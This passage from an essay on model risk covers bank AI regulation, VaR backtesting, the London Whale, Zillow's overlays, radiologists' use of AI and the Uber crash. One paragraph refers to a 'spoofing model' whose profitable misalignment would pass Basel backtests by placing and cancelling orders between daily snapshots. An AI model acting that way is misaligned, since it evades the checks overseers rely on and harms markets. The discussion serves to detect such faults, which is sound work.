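SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI, which produces material such as text and images, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. The guidance does cover the loan network, which is neither generative nor agentic. If the bank has a language model summarize applicants' bank statements for the network, the guidance still covers only the network, although a validator could question the summaries as input data.

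The agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance. In July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

Bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers in September that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks.

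On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI after an executive order that autumn. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. It suggests ranking a system by the harm it could do, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore rank above a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This seems a better guide to danger than technical complexity. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also suggests that monitoring might cover rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. The law firm stresses that the framework sets no expectations for banks, so a bank can ignore this suggestion.

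Regulators elsewhere have drawn the boundary more widely:

| Country | Rules | Take effect | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2 | April 2026 | Excluded |
| United Kingdom | SS1/23 | May 2024 | Included if it fits the definition of a model |
| Canada | Guideline E-23 | May 2027 | Included |
| Singapore | AI risk management guidelines | October 2027 and October 2028 | Included |

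Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority wrote SS1/23 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to allow for qualitative output, so the definition can cover language models without naming them. Each bank must name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, published the new version of E-23 in September 2025 for all federally regulated financial institutions. E-23's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods and makes no exception for generative ones.

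Singapore's rules are the broadest. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to every financial institution and every AI technology, in proportion to the risk. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, lists two phases, with oversight and risk management systems in 2027 and controls over each AI system's life cycle in 2028. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will answer for AI in the services they deliver even when a third party built or runs it. The regulator is less sure what to ask for on AI agents and will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would help, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*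 (2026).

Of these four sets of rules, only Britain's both covers generative AI and is already in force. The American exclusion of generative AI may matter less than it appears to, because a bank faces no criticism for ignoring SR 26-2 anyway.

### People who trust the numbers and people who don't

A regulator can ask a bank to have a risk committee, but the committee's members decide how to interpret a validator's report. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011), by the risk management scholar Anette Mikes, examines how bank risk staff make such judgments. It draws on detailed studies of two banks and 53 further interviews at five others, all between 2001 and 2010. Mikes found that some risk departments were *quantitative enthusiasts*, who tried to measure as much as they could and wanted managers to be guided by the results. Others were *quantitative skeptics*, who used the same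 kinds of figures to prompt discussion and also gave top managers scenarios and their own opinions about risks that had yet to appear in the data.

Enthusiasts on the loan committee would see that the model's forecasts matched the results and approve it. Skeptics might ask what sort of person was getting these loans, and so happen to discover the refinancing. But if committee members don't trust numbers much, a forceful head of lending can talk them out of an unwelcome one. Seven banks are too few to show which kind of department prevents more losses.

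Mikes was partly answering Power, who sees much of risk management as defensive. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power argues that people who manage an organization's risks also risk being blamed if things go wrong. They start to manage that risk too, by choosing records they can defend afterwards over judgments that might prove wrong.

Suppose the validator notices many repeat borrowers and feels uneasy. The validator could write, "These people probably can't afford the loans, and we should stop until we know," but that would be embarrassing if the borrowers turned out to be fine. The validator could instead write, "The definition of repayment is subject to limitations and should be monitored." This is true and protects the validator whatever happens, but a committee member reading it wouldn't know the validator was worried.

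Mikes's skeptics are evidence that risk staff don't have to work this way. It is hard to say how many staff do, because Power argued the point in an essay without measuring it, and a careful record looks much like a defensive one until someone needs to act on it.

### The case against the three lines

The British Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after banks were caught manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), said that the three lines of defence had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It said that responsibilities had blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people bringing in the money, and that much of the work had turned into box-ticking.

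The Commission's separate report that year on HBOS, a British bank that collapsed in 2008, gives an example. HBOS had a group risk department, but a succession of its directors lacked what SR 11-7 calls competence, influence and incentives. They had little experience of running a risk function, their department ranked below the lending divisions, and they knew that their next promotion would probably come from elsewhere in the bank.

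Defenders of the three lines mostly accept this history and blame the way banks applied the idea. In *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto list weak incentives among risk-takers and a lack of independence and skill among those overseeing them. They would keep the three lines and add a fourth, made up of external auditors and bank supervisors. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which had promoted the model, revised it in 2020, dropping "defense" from the name and giving firms more freedom to arrange the roles as long as internal audit stayed independent.

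The defenders are right that better people would have helped HBOS, but this concedes much of the Commission's point. A bank with a weak risk department can have the same organization chart as a bank with a strong one, so nobody can take reassurance from the chart. Adding a fourth box doesn't change that, especially if the people in it rely on the bank's own records.

Extra checkers can also make the earlier ones careless. Suppose a developer working alone catches 80 percent of a model's faults. If the bank adds a validator who catches half of the rest, only 10 percent get through. But if the developer becomes less careful because the validator will check the model anyway, and catches only 60 percent, the validator still catches half of the rest and 20 percent get through. The bank is then paying for a second check but is no better protected than it was with the developer alone. Nobody has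 good figures for how often this happens, but it is a reason to track how many faults each person finds. The risk applies equally to AI companies, which some researchers now advise to adopt the three lines.

The Commission's remedy was to make named senior managers personally responsible, which Britain began doing in 2016. SS1/23 takes the same approach by requiring banks to name a manager responsible for model risk. This addresses the blurring of responsibility but, if Power is right, it also gives that manager another reason to want a defensible file.

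### When a model has no theory behind it

A validator can check a traditional credit model against economic theory. Economists have reasons to expect that people with heavy debts relative to their income will default more often, so if a regression gives the opposite result, the developer has to explain why. SR 11-7 called for a model's design to have support in published research and industry practice. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or to compare the model with others.

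The validator of the loan network can still check where the data came from and whether the code does what the developer intended, and can test the network on loans from years left out of its training data.

The validator can also compare forecasts with results once the loans have ended. If the network predicts that 200 of 5,000 borrowers (4 percent) will default, and borrowers default independently, the actual number should fall between about 173 and 227 in 95 percent of cases. A count of 190 would be consistent with the forecast. The true range is wider, because many borrowers default together in a recession. The count also takes two years to arrive, which is why the regulators recommended early-warning measures for models with long horizons. A bigger problem is that the 190 excludes everyone who refinanced, just as the training data did, so the test uses the same definition of repayment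 as the model and can't reveal that the definition is wrong.

The validator can also change the inputs and see how the output changes. If the network has 40 inputs and the validator tries a low, a middle and a high value of each, covering every pair of inputs takes 7,020 runs, which is easy. Covering every combination of all 40 would take about 12 quintillion. A theory would give the validator some grounds for ignoring most of those combinations. Without one, the validator has to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the network behaves much the same between the tested points.

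Comparing the network with a plain regression is more promising, if the validator concentrates on the applicants they disagree about. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match with another model can give "a false degree of comfort". Here, a regression trained on the same definition of repayment would share some of the network's flaw. But the network is probably better at identifying people who refinance, so the applicants it rates much more highly than the regression may include a lot of people on their third loan. Reading fifty of their files could well be enough to expose the problem.

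Loan officers may notice a problem with the model before the validator does. Under SR 11-7, banks were to track *overrides*, cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output, because a high rate often means that the model needs work. If officers keep rejecting applicants the model approved, and note "third refinancing in two years" as the reason, the validator gets both an early sign of a problem and an explanation. SR 26-2 has no passage on overrides. A bank with an opaque model would be wise to keep tracking them anyway, because loan officers can give reasons that the model's output lacks.

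## How firms put a price on model error

A bank may decide to use a model even though it still has doubts about it after validation. It can then make the traders who use the model bear the cost of that uncertainty. The bank can hold more capital against their positions and charge them for that capital, let them book less profit on each trade, or limit how much they may buy. Staff can also adjust the model's outputs by hand, for example by taking 2 percent off every valuation because they suspect the model is too optimistic.

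Capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Shareholders expect a return on it, so a desk (a team that trades one kind of product) earns less for the bank if its model requires more capital. This gives the traders a reason to want a more accurate model, but also a reason to want one that shows less risk, whether or not it is more accurate.

### The Basel backtest

The most precise charge of this kind applies to value-at-risk, the statistic the clearing bank used to set collateral. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99 percent level is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a bigger loss is called an *exception*. A sound model should have about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

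The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes minimum standards that each country then puts into its own law. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank to multiply the capital requirement from its own models by at least 1.5, and this multiplier rises at the fifth exception in a year. The probabilities below come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

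| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that a sound model has at least this many | Chance that a model with a true 3% rate has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | – | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% | 23.7% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 77.9% |

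If the days are independent, the chance that a sound model has exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chances of zero to four exceptions are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 percent, which add up to 89.2 percent. A bank with a sound model therefore has five or more exceptions, and incurs a penalty, 10.8 percent of the time.

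If losses exceed the model's figure on 3 percent of days instead of 1 percent, the model will still have four or fewer exceptions 12.8 percent of the time, and the bank will then pay nothing extra. If the true rate is 2 percent, twice what the bank claims, this will happen 43.9 percent of the time.

Moving the threshold to seven exceptions would pass nearly all the sound models, but it would also miss the 3 percent model 37.5 percent of the time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision concluded that no single threshold works. It therefore raises the charge in steps as exceptions increase within the amber zone, where the bank can present more information about its model. In the red zone, the supervisor can ban the model.

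A short calculation gives almost every multiplier in the table. For example, five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2 percent. If daily results follow a normal curve, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1 percent of days is about 13 percent larger than the loss it exceeds on 2 percent of days, so the multiplier rises by about 13 percent, from 1.50 to 1.70. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal curve predicts. The Committee writes that this concern was an important factor in choosing the increments, but its effect on them is hard to see.

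For a bank whose models produce a requirement of $1 billion, the fifth exception adds $200 million of capital. If the bank charges its desks 10 percent a year for capital, that is $20 million a year. The first four exceptions leave the multiplier where it was. The size of an exception doesn't affect the multiplier either. According to Risk.net's *JP Morgan’s VAR multiplier increases following Q2 breach*, the bank had a loss 122 percent larger than its value-at-risk, and this counted as one exception, just as a loss one dollar over the line would have. (Its multiplier rose to 3.85, on an older scale that ran from 3 to 4.)

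The multiplier applies to the whole bank, so one desk's poor model can raise costs for all the others. Each desk therefore also has its own backtest. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99 percent level, or 30 at the 97.5 percent level, has to use the regulators' standard formula, which usually requires more capital. This test catches only very bad models. According to the Committee's probabilities, a model with a true exception rate of 3 percent would have a 96 percent chance of staying within the 12-exception limit.

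If a bank can't calculate its value-at-risk or its profit for a day, that day counts as an exception under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's rules. This rule deserves copying elsewhere because it stops a bank from improving its record by losing the data.

### Reserves for a valuation that may be wrong

A backtest needs a result to compare with the forecast, but a bank that sells a client a custom ten-year derivative may not see a market price for it until the contract ends. The bank values the contract with a model, and another bank's model might give a different value.

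The EU's 2016 regulation on prudent valuation turned this disagreement into a deduction from capital. The bank looks at the values that other plausible models give and picks a prudent value, PV, at which it is 90 percent confident it could sell the position or do better. It compares this with the fair value in its accounts, FV. In the simpler version of the formula, the deduction for model risk is

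0.5 × (FV − PV).

Suppose a bank's model values a contract at €10 million, while other plausible models value it at between €8.8 million and €10.3 million. The bank is 90 percent confident that it could get at least €9.2 million for the contract, so it deducts half of the €0.8 million difference, or €0.4 million.

The formula halves the gap because a bank has many such contracts and the errors should partly cancel out. That is reasonable if the errors are unrelated. But if the bank values 500 contracts with one flawed model, the valuations may all be wrong in the same direction, as the rating agencies found with mortgages. The range of plausible models also depends on what other banks use. If they have all adopted the same flawed model, the range will be narrow and the deduction small.

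### A model that its users disliked

Much of the market for CDOs settled on a single family of models, the Gaussian copula. These models estimate how likely the debts in a pool are to default together, and so what each tranche is worth. In *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) drew on interviews with 29 quants to find out what people in investment banks and hedge funds thought of the models. They held eight of the interviews before the crisis of 2007–2008, so hindsight can't explain those answers. Five of the eight quants gave an opinion of the model, and four of them were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it.

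Quants objected that correlation is a property of the whole pool, so traders should have been able to price every tranche with the same figure. In practice, traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. One quant agreed with people who called the pricing model "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

The quants kept using the model anyway, largely because of bonuses. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and the model values it at $95 million. If the bank books the $5 million difference as profit immediately, all of it counts toward the trader's bonus that year. If the bank spreads the profit over ten years, the trader gets credit for $500,000 a year and will probably leave long before the end. Setting aside a $2 million reserve for model error would reduce the immediate profit to $3 million.

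Auditors became stricter about immediate profits after the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, which had booked them freely on energy contracts. They wanted the inputs to be observable and the deal to be properly hedged with other trades that would offset its losses. In practice, they accepted a correlation as "observed" if a trader had calculated it from market prices using the standard model. Risk controllers judged hedges with the same model, so a trader with a better model would have chosen hedges that looked wrong to them, and could have lost money for years while everyone else kept pricing with the standard one.

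Banks could also check their prices through a service called Totem. Every month it sent them made-up CDOs to value, then returned the other banks' anonymized answers. One interviewee said the finance department would be pleased as long as the bank's prices were close to the average. J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version of the copula that became standard, but even J.P. Morgan did not initially use it for its own valuations. The bank switched to it about a year later because everyone else had.

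This had benefits. Traders at rival firms could agree on a correlation in the evening and work out the price the next morning, and accountants had something they could check. The departments that MacKenzie and Spears studied also survived. Their losses were sometimes around a billion dollars, but the losses that crippled whole banks came mostly from the mortgage CDOs that the rating agencies had graded.

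But these checks measured uncertainty about a model by how far a bank's prices were from other banks'. A bank with a better model would therefore have seemed to be taking more risk than one that used the standard model, even if the second bank's own quants thought the standard model was wrong.

### The London Whale

Traders can also reduce what they pay by getting the bank to change its model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) uses the bank's emails to trace one such attempt. JPMorgan had told its Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of excess deposits, to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank needs. In December 2011 the office's head of credit trading, Javier Martin-Artajo, sent back a plan to cut them by $13 billion. About $7 billion would come from changing the models, and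 only $2 billion from reducing the positions.

In January the office's London traders bought large amounts of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. By January 16 they had exceeded their own value-at-risk limit of $95 million and the whole bank's limit of $125 million. Instead of telling them to sell, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary bank-wide limit of $140 million on January 23. It would last until the end of the month, when the traders expected to have a new model. Dimon later told the Subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk staff.

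Patrick Hagan, a quant who worked with the traders, built the new model. He had never designed a value-at-risk model before and said he felt "rushed". During the bank's review, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (the quantitative research group). The reviewers noticed that the calculation relied on spreadsheets filled in by hand, called this "error prone", and asked the office to automate it. They approved the model on January 30 before the office had done so, and it never did. JPMorgan's own task force later found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

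The new model cut the office's value-at-risk for January 27 from $132 million to $66 million. A spreadsheet error probably contributed. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, and the task force thought this had roughly halved the volatility. Hagan told the Subcommittee that he was "very surprised" by how much the figure fell, but nobody questioned it at the time.

Someone recommended lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match the new model, but JPMorgan left it unchanged, so the traders could buy far more without exceeding it. The net face value of their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. On April 6, the office's value-at-risk was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. The trades lost at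 least $6.2 billion in 2012.

The traders did have a case against the old model. Hagan pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded its 95 percent value-at-risk on any day in the previous year, when an accurate model would have led to 12 or 13 such days. If the days were independent, the chance of none was about three in a million. JPMorgan also denied that it had changed the model to let the traders take more risk, and said the project had been under way for more than a year. But evidence that the old figure was too high in one year did not show that the new figure was right, especially for a portfolio that was about to triple. The reviewers had done little backtesting, partly because the office lacked the data.

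The office got a separate warning when JPMorgan's estimate of how much the portfolio might lose over a year in very stressed markets rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion in late February. The office's chief market risk officer, Peter Weiland, wrote that the numbers "look like garbage", and later explained that he meant they were unreliable. He had some reason to think so, because the measure was new and technical problems had stopped it for five weeks. The estimate's close match with the eventual loss is also partly a coincidence, since the traders kept adding to the portfolio in March. But the measure also determined how much capital the portfolio needed, so the traders were already campaigning to change it. It would have been better for someone without a stake in the capital charge to investigate the $6.3 billion estimate.

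JPMorgan concluded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the Chief Investment Office's "judgment, execution and escalation" had been poor. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers measured risk. A bank could go further and cut the risk limit in proportion whenever a new model lowers measured risk. If the new model proves better, traders can then argue for a higher limit on its merits.

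### Zillow's overlays

Adjusting a model's outputs by hand may leave much less of a record than changing the model itself. Zillow, the American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes to resell. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing the business, having written down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter.

Investors sued Zillow, and the judge's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarizes their allegations. At first, Zillow set its offers using an algorithm and the opinions of specialist pricing analysts. It wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month but was falling behind its competitors, so it started "Project Ketchup", which added systematic "overlays" to the prices. The investors say the overlays made Zillow overpay while it told the market that its pricing models had improved. A jury has yet to hear the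 case, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

Overlays make it harder to learn from a model's mistakes. Suppose an algorithm values a house at $300,000, an overlay raises the offer to $315,000, and the firm buys the house and later sells it for $290,000. The firm loses $25,000 before costs, of which $10,000 comes from the algorithm and $15,000 from the overlay. If the firm records only the final offer, the whole loss looks like the algorithm's error. Engineers might then change a model that was nearly right, or managers might blame the model for their own decision.

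An overlay applies one decision to thousands of cases, whereas a loan officer's override affects only one, and the reason for the overlay may be unrelated to accuracy. A firm that uses overlays should keep the model's original output next to the adjusted one, backtest both, and record who chose the adjustment and why.

### Errors with no history

Charging for errors works best when they are frequent enough to tally. If a desk's value-at-risk estimate is consistently too low, losses will exceed it often enough within a year or two to raise the desk's costs, and somebody fixes the model. The people who impose the charge don't need to understand the model, which makes the method attractive for opaque ones.

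Backtesting works badly for rare failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in ten years on average, or once in 2,500 trading days. The chance that a given 250-day backtest includes such a failure is under 10 percent. If it does, the failure counts as one exception, and the first four exceptions carry no penalty. The bank could set aside a reserve instead, but with no earlier cases it would have to guess the amount. The rule of three has the same difficulty, but a number in a bank's accounts looks more authoritative than one in a tester's report.

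Basel's backtest also counts only losses, so it would miss misalignment that makes money, like the spoofing model's. A second Basel test includes gains. It compares a trading desk's daily profit as calculated by its risk model with the profit calculated by its pricing system. But this test assumes that the desk held the previous evening's positions all day, so a model that places and cancels orders between one evening and the next could pass it every time.

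The Basel rule that would help most with early signs of model error is probably the requirement that a bank document and explain every exception, including the first four, which leave the multiplier at 1.5. An exception that nobody can explain is worth investigating even if the multiplier doesn't change. Someone outside the trading desk should provide the explanation, because the traders have a reason to avoid an investigation.

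A bank could ask for the same explanation when a desk makes much more than is likely under its model. Basel doesn't require this, and most of the explanations would be routine. But the spoofing model's best days would also need explaining, so someone would have to record where the money came from.

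## How doubt passes to users, customers and insurers

When a firm uses reserves and capital charges, it bears the cost of a model's errors itself. It can also pass its uncertainty about the model to others, such as the employee who reads the model's output, the company that buys the model or an insurer.

A good argument for passing doubt to users is that they know things about their own setting that the maker doesn't. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) quotes a student who was building software to detect cancer and couldn't judge the limits of his X-ray data. Unlike a radiologist, he didn't know "what the X-ray machine looks like."

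A radiologist who uses AI software needs evidence about how it behaves, and the time and authority to overrule it. If the radiologist notices something odd, other hospitals won't benefit unless the software's maker hears about it.

### Radiologists and an unexplained second opinion

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours, starting in January 2019. One department's AI tool marked possible nodules on lung scans, another's marked suspected cancers on mammograms, and a third's estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their outputs. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's.

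In every department Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the tool's results differed from the radiologist's judgment in most of the observed cases, but only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds because of it. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighboring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this *AI interrogation*, a slightly misleading name because the radiologist is investigating the lung and learns nothing about the network.

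The breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool marked a lot of harmless tissue, and they mostly dismissed its marks after a quick look. "I blow so many things off," one said. If a proper check took two minutes and 80 patients a day needed one, the checks would add 2 hours and 40 minutes to about five hours of reading. The absence of a mark was no more useful to them, since a radiologist who was worried about a spot could not safely cancel a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked it.

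The bone-age tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", whereas the radiologists matched each X-ray to a book of standard images, mostly a year apart in age. When the tool's answer differed from theirs, they could only recheck the same X-ray against the same book, and they usually kept their first answer. Two of them wondered aloud whether the tool used the wrist bones, but neither knew. The hospital had not installed software that could have shown them.

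All these doctors had the authority to overrule the tool, but only the lung department had both a rich source of separate evidence and a habit of using it. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the tool's perceived usefulness also mattered. A study of one hospital can't show which of these factors mattered most. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the doctors who ignored the tool did worse, because they lacked full records of the patients' later outcomes.

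Lebovitz and colleagues argue that a person who doesn't engage with an AI's output is close to being part of an automated process. That is true of someone who accepts every answer, but a doctor who ignores every answer is practicing medicine as before, with one added step. The hospital's records would look the same for both and would show that a human had reviewed every case.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let doctors see how it reaches its recommendations. Lebovitz and colleagues also want better explanations but warn that doctors need time and motivation to use them.

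The tools did not automatically improve when radiologists disagreed with them. Once American regulators had approved a medical AI system, it could not keep learning from use, and the vendor needed further approval to release an updated version. Even if a doctor repeatedly rejected the same kind of false mark, the tool would not change unless somebody told the vendor.

The tools have improved a great deal since 2019, and Knowable Magazine describes AI in radiology as now matching or exceeding doctors' performance. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar want a clear separation between the work of AI and that of radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said. If this means that AI reads some scans alone, it will save a lot of duplicated work, but nobody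 will form the independent opinion that might expose an error in its readings.

Investment bankers have a similar problem with their analytical software. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021), Anthony spent two years studying four groups in one bank and found two distinct ways of validating financial analyses. Anthony was interested in *black boxing*, or trusting a tool without understanding how it works. Anthony's *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018) points out that such tools contain assumptions workers would once have made themselves. A banker who picks eight similar companies by hand to value a ninth will probably know if two of them have just merged with rivals. If software picks the eight, the banker can check all the arithmetic and still miss the mergers.

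### The moral crumple zone

A person who is supposed to check a system may also take the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas this person protects the system's reputation.

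One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer classed its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Many American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

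The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause by the time the public heard about the overdoses. Elish therefore expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and they seem to have had a chance to step in.

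Elish writes about public blame, but misplaced blame can also hide early signs of a fault. Google's reports on its self-driving test cars attributed nearly all their accidents to human drivers, and a surprising number of these were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have been driving in ways the people behind them did not expect, although rear-end collisions are common in city traffic anyway. Once each collision is recorded as the other driver's fault, engineers have little reason to examine the collisions together.

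### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data.

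| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The system assumed she was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | The system discarded her earlier movements at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The system again assumed she was standing still |
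| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The system recognized an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turned the wheel |

The system kept failing to predict where Herzberg was going because it restarted its tracking of her each time it reclassified her. Uber had also not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

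Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then, hard braking could not prevent the collision, so the system did not brake hard even to make the impact less severe.

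Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off, as they always were when Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought Volvo's and Uber's systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash.

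Uber expected the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds.

The operator only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a working brake and steering wheel. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and it gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

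But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, and that the test unit had no formal safety plan. Uber could check on its operators by watching recordings from an in-car camera, but rarely did. It had given this operator an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing causes, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

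Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's idea is therefore a better account of who was punished than of what caused the crash.

Uber's operators could use a tablet to tag odd behavior by the car, which engineers could then investigate. But operators could tag only what they noticed, and the tablet showed the route and the car's movement. The car's data recorded the system switching between classifying a woman as a vehicle and as a bicycle, but the tablet did not show this.

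After the crash, Uber made several changes that the operator could not have made herself. It put a second operator back in the cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It made Volvo's safety systems available, kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and let the car brake hard to soften a collision.

### Developers who leave harm to the next company

Uber both built the driving system and employed the person supervising it. More often, several companies contribute to an AI product, and each can assume that another is handling the risks. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm but thought somebody else, usually elsewhere in the supply chain, should deal with it.

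One interviewee, whose work other developers could use for almost anything, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. A customer might use the pipe for gun barrels, he said, but "I didn't make the gun". Another, who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had built. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and he believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A third, who led the technical work on virtual-reality software for defense clients, was glad that program managers stood between him and the users.

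Software engineers deliberately build programs from *modules*, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This works well if a short description of a module covers everything that matters to the next engineer. Nobody can write such a description of an opaque model, so an engineer who receives one as a module learns of only some of the doubt about it.

Sometimes a developer notices a problem. A client asked one interviewee's team to build what it called "object tracking" for a garment factory. She watched the footage and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would have recorded a worker on a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. The team avoided the work, but the client could take the same request to another supplier, whose engineers might not watch the footage.

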